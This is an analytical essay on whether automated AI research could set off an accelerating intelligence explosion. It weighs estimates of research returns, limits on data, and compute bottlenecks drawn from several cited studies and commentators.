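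While people do the research, effort E grows through hiring. Efficiency S can then grow at a steady rate only if E^λ rises as fast as S^β, so each doubling of effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so E is proportional to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ−β). If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, though progress never stops.

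Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which is hard to believe. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the ratio of the exponents, and how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between them.

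If the model is taken literally, the doublings in this case get so short that S becomes infinite after about 19 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats such a result as a sign that the model must break down before then. Ord also shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If that time stays fixed, growth may still be faster than exponential.

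Trip time matters for data because a better pretraining corpus has no effect until a model has trained on it. Large training runs can take three months or more, but in the example above the third doubling takes only 2.6 months. From then on, efficiency would have to double faster than a developer could pretrain a model. To get around this, Chan and colleagues suggest improving an existing model through post-training and making training more efficient, but they don't know how much either can help.

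### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of research papers. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, model the same loop and count better data as part of software. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year in natural logarithms), based mainly on the compute needed to run a model, by the growth rate of staff at AI companies (0.86 a year). The table also includes a 2024 study of computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

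| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

All but one of these ranges include 1, so the estimates do not settle whether progress would accelerate. They also depend on poor measures. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which came from computer vision. Several estimates assume that efficiency improves about threefold a year. If the true figure is tenfold, as Ho now guesses, r would be about twice as high. But training compute was growing rapidly throughout the period, and if some of the measured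 efficiency gains depend on that growth, r would be lower with fixed compute.

Another problem is that researchers measure training efficiency, while the loop depends on research labour. Better training data mostly improves training efficiency, which gives a developer a more capable model for the same compute rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues have to assume that research labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, and they call the assumption questionable.

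Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI already does all the research and adds a second condition for acceleration. AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or those tasks will slow overall progress. The central estimate for this condition is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the simulations only sample from the range of published figures, so this share isn't a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

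### A data channel with a ceiling

These estimates treat efficiency as a single quantity, but data and models may not keep improving for the same length of time. Suppose r is 1.2 and data supplies 65% of logarithmic progress, as in the small-scale experiment by Patel and Han. Each doubling of research then brings 0.78 doublings of efficiency from data and 0.42 from models. Neither source could sustain acceleration alone, but together they can. If the gains from data run out, r falls to about 0.4 and progress slows.

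The change could be abrupt. Suppose λ is 1 and better data can raise efficiency by at most another factor of 10. When data reaches that limit, total efficiency would be about 35 times higher and the pace of progress 1.8 times the starting pace. Once the data gains stop, the pace would drop to about 0.6 of the starting pace, and after one more doubling of efficiency, to about a quarter. Real data gains would probably fade gradually, because repeated filtering brings diminishing returns, so the drop would be gentler.

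Patel and Han say in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that developers can improve a fixed body of text only so far, which is a reason to expect some such limit. They did not test whether synthetic text removes the limit, and say they have no particular reason to think it doesn't.

The example assumes that the 65% share from small pretraining runs applies to all software progress, including reinforcement learning. It also assumes that r stays constant and that research effort speeds up both channels in the same way. When data work stops producing gains, staff and AI agents could move to improving models, but this would raise the pace only once and leave r unchanged.

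It also assumes the two channels are independent, so their gains multiply. In the experiment, changing both data and models gave a much smaller gain than the product of the separate gains. In Patel and Han's figures, newer models accounted for 48% of the joint gain on a log scale when measured with the oldest corpus, but only 8% with the newest. With those shares, an r of 1.2 would fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 once data gains ended. For acceleration to continue after that, r would have to start above about 2.9 or data would have to supply less than a sixth of progress.

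The ceiling may not be fixed, because developers keep finding new sources of data. The table varies the data channel and holds the other assumptions constant.

| Gains from data | Effect on overall progress |
|---|---|
| Respond to research as before | r stays at 1.2 and progress accelerates |
| Reach a fixed ceiling | r falls to 0.42 and progress slows |
| Grow at a steady rate set by outside sources | Progress settles at a steady rate, about 1.7 times that of the data gains |
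| Respond to research, but less than before | Progress accelerates if the response is at least three quarters as strong |

In the third case, people and the physical world supply new data at their own pace. Models add their own improvements, but the loop can move faster than that supply only briefly. In the fourth, AI systems find or create the new data. Acceleration therefore requires AI systems to improve data nearly as much with each doubling of effort as people have by drawing on existing human work, but it doesn't require an unlimited stock of text.

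### Automating the data work

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson makes the fullest case that a data loop can speed up. His argument depends partly on AI being able to do the data work. Agents can already match specialists at selecting data when given a score to optimize, but building environments for reinforcement learning is harder to automate.

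Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds such environments for several leading developers. He told Transformer that a shortage of human experts severely limits the work. For example, his company builds tasks that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Designing these tasks takes people who are good at such attacks, and few are at the top level. He expects that trying to go much faster would produce "slop". Recording experts at their ordinary jobs would not help much yet, because the recordings are too unstructured for current training methods.

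AI companies have so far eased the shortage by spending more. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Over the past two years, AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer, though they spend tens of billions on compute. The total cost of data is higher, because it includes staff time and the compute used to generate examples. But more spending doesn't quickly produce more experts. If experts remain necessary, the growth of gains from data will depend on their supply, which is set outside the loop.

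Davidson replies that this limit is easiest to escape in AI research. A company can see where its models fail at the company's own work and build tasks to correct those failures. Models can spend a long time writing good demonstrations, tests and marking criteria, and the company's own experts can help until AI surpasses them. This is plausible for coding and for experiments with clear results. It is less convincing for skills such as choosing a research direction, and McIntyre's example shows that experts can be scarce even in a purely digital part of AI research.

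### Compute for experiments and training

Automated researchers also need to test their ideas, and the case for acceleration assumes they can do so without much more compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive a different condition for each way compute and research labour might combine.

| Relation between compute and labour | Condition for acceleration with fixed compute |
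|---|---|
| Labour can replace compute | r > 1 |
| Each can partly make up for the other | (1 − γ)·r > 1, where γ is compute's weight in research |
| Compute is indispensable | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

The last condition is so strict that, if it held, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. For the middle case, Ho and Whitfill estimate γ at about two thirds. They base this on OpenAI's 2024 spending of about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, adjusted for equity and for staff who do no research. This value of γ cuts r to a third, which brings all their central estimates below 1.

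The evidence does not show which case is right. Whitfill and Wu's data suggest that labour can replace compute if they assume small experiments are good enough, but that compute is indispensable if they assume experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues regard this as an open question, because developers already extrapolate from very small runs and might learn to do it better.

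Many data experiments are small. An agent can compare two filters by training a model with 125 million parameters, and Davidson points out that it can reuse the same corpus every time. But as the tests of filters and mixtures showed, the best choice for a small model may be wrong for a large one. Automated researchers might produce thousands of promising recipes and still need large runs to find out which work.

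Training compute may limit progress in a different way, because some improvements help only as training runs grow. Davidson calculates that if progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, r would also be half as large, so an r of 1.2 would become 0.6. Davidson thinks this limit could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but classes it as a shortage of compute rather than data.

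Data might offer a way around this limit. In the review of software progress for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that the dependence on scale applies less clearly to data, and that building better reinforcement learning environments might be enough for an explosion. But Ho also warns that gains from data may depend on scale too. On balance, Ho expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15%.

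If a large share of progress comes from data, training compute is therefore less of an obstacle, but the loop is more exposed to a ceiling on data. Ho and Whitfill also say this reliance on data could lower the odds of an explosion. They add that AI systems might raise the ceiling by checking and filtering data, writing more varied problems and building environments.

### Data better than people can produce

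Verified data must also cover enough of the skills the loop needs. AI research has an advantage here because an agent can change a training recipe and measure the result. But Will DePue argues in *A Stargate for Data* that developers are quickly running out of hard tasks for reinforcement learning.

Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A developer may need more examples like those it already has, better examples of the same skills, or examples of a skill for which it has none. Davidson doubts that the first shortage will stop the loop, because better software lets a model learn more from the same amount of data. The other two seem more serious.

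Past improvements in data quality came largely from drawing on human work. Filters find the best human text, experts write solutions, and engineers turn existing software into tasks for models to reproduce. Once AI is better than the best people at a skill, their work no longer helps. Models must then construct data better than any they have seen, for example by thinking for a long time about a problem and training their successors to reach the same answer faster. Davidson expects this to take more effort but still work, since it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it.

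AI's own inventions create another gap. Current models can work with the Transformer because they were trained on millions of explanations, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such body of text exists, and a few research papers would not be enough to train a model that needs many examples. The system could match human researchers on familiar methods but do worse than them on its own new ones. Davidson calls the effort needed to close this gap a "paradigm tax". AI systems could close it by writing millions of varied examples or by developing ways to learn from fewer.

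Davidson's main claim is that these problems slow the loop but don't stop it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. If successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so the steps still get shorter. In the standard model, a constant handicap lowers k but does not change r.

The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. If it grew by half with each step, the same improvements would take 18, 20 and 23 months, and progress would slow. This could happen if each generation of models needed harder problems that took increasing work to create and check. Davidson's argument does not rule this out, and no one has measured how the work needed to produce useful data changes above the human level. As an indirect test, Davidson suggests checking whether progress has slowed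 in fields where training data is already close to the best that people can produce. If it has not, the effect is probably small.

### From AI research to other work

An AI system could become superhuman at AI research and still be poor at running a company or developing a drug. Davidson argues that it would first invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and then gather the remaining data in a few months, instead of learning those jobs through today's inefficient methods. The AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained to play chess cannot play Go. The Transformer was designed for text and now also handles images and sound. Davidson therefore expects a learning algorithm developed on digital tasks to work on real-world ones, with a few real-world tasks used as a check.

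Tom Reed rejects this step in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), arguing that the data a model would need for most jobs does not exist, and that even the most efficient learner learns nothing without data. The web has plenty of writing about how to negotiate or raise money, but few records of people doing either from start to finish. Reed compares training on such text to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code people put online is the work itself.

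Reed does not think that simulation can fill the gap. A system that has never had access to a real task cannot tell whether its simulation is accurate. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepts on one popular benchmark. Some information, such as how customers respond to a new product, also does not exist until the product reaches them, so an isolated data centre could not work it out. Reed expects a closed loop to raise test scores rapidly but improve practical ability much less.

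The same objection applies to inventing the learning algorithm. An automated researcher needs a varied set of real problems to choose between two candidate algorithms. Davidson accepts that some real problems are necessary but thinks a modest sample will do. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who ran the data experiment with Han, is closer to Reed's view. Transformer quotes him as suspecting that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field in which they are meant to be competent.

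Human learning supports Davidson's view up to a point. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars needed vastly more experience, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. But the teenager has already spent years in the physical world and can practise on a real road. The example shows that a good learner needs little data for a new skill, but it doesn't show that the learner can do without data altogether.

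Reed also doubts that AI research can run in isolation, since it includes managing huge computing clusters and making the chips in them. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work. Even then, developers would need months of recordings and would have to learn how to train on them. Chip production lies outside a software-only loop, so this objection applies mainly to later growth, while the difficulty of learning research judgement applies from the start.

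### Jump, faster pace or acceleration

These disagreements lead to different forecasts, which are easy to confuse because all begin with faster progress. In a one-time jump, AI quickly uses up a set of improvements and the pace then returns to normal. In a steady speed-up, AI multiplies the pace by a constant factor. In true acceleration, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. The table gives an example of each, with the length of each doubling in months. A doubling normally takes 4.5 months, and the last row uses the case that Chan and colleagues worked through.

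| Course | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Steady, twice as fast | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Acceleration | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The accelerating course is the slowest of the three at first, and its doublings don't become shorter than the steady speed-up's until the fourth doubling. A year in which the pace of progress doubles, as METR's staff estimated for Anthropic, therefore fits any of the three.

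A bottleneck can also allow a very large jump in the pace of progress before it levels off. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an earlier essay by Davidson, considers a formula in which compute and labour complement each other. In that formula, if compute is fixed, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about 30 times faster. An article by Phil Trammell on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page describes another possible cap, the difficulty of dividing research among millions of AI workers and combining their results.

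Davidson leans towards acceleration but is far from certain. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), written in November 2026 after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, examines the loop in three stages. More capable models had added much more research labour than Davidson expected. That labour had roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, which is evidence against the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, though compute could still become a limit later. Research effort had also produced slightly more progress than expected. Davidson updated moderately towards an explosion but wrote that it "still could go either way". Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster.

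If Ho is right, progress would be faster until training compute held it back, unless data provided a way around that limit. McIntyre gives no forecast for the whole loop, but if his experts remain essential, the skills they teach will improve only as fast as companies can find and train those experts. Reed and Patel expect abilities outside programming and AI research to spread field by field, as companies put models to work and collect data on the results. In terms of the ceiling example, outside sources would set the long-run rate.

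In a July 2026 note, two METR researchers list data among several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration early. They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They ask developers to publish more of the figures that would help settle the question. Chan and colleagues name one such set of figures, which shows how research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

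Those figures would help to show whether r is above 1 for AI research, but not whether Reed is right about other kinds of work. Davidson and Reed could both expect coding scores to rise sharply. They disagree about work such as drug development or management, where Davidson expects a superhuman learner to catch up within months of gaining access to real tasks, and Reed expects it to need years of practice.
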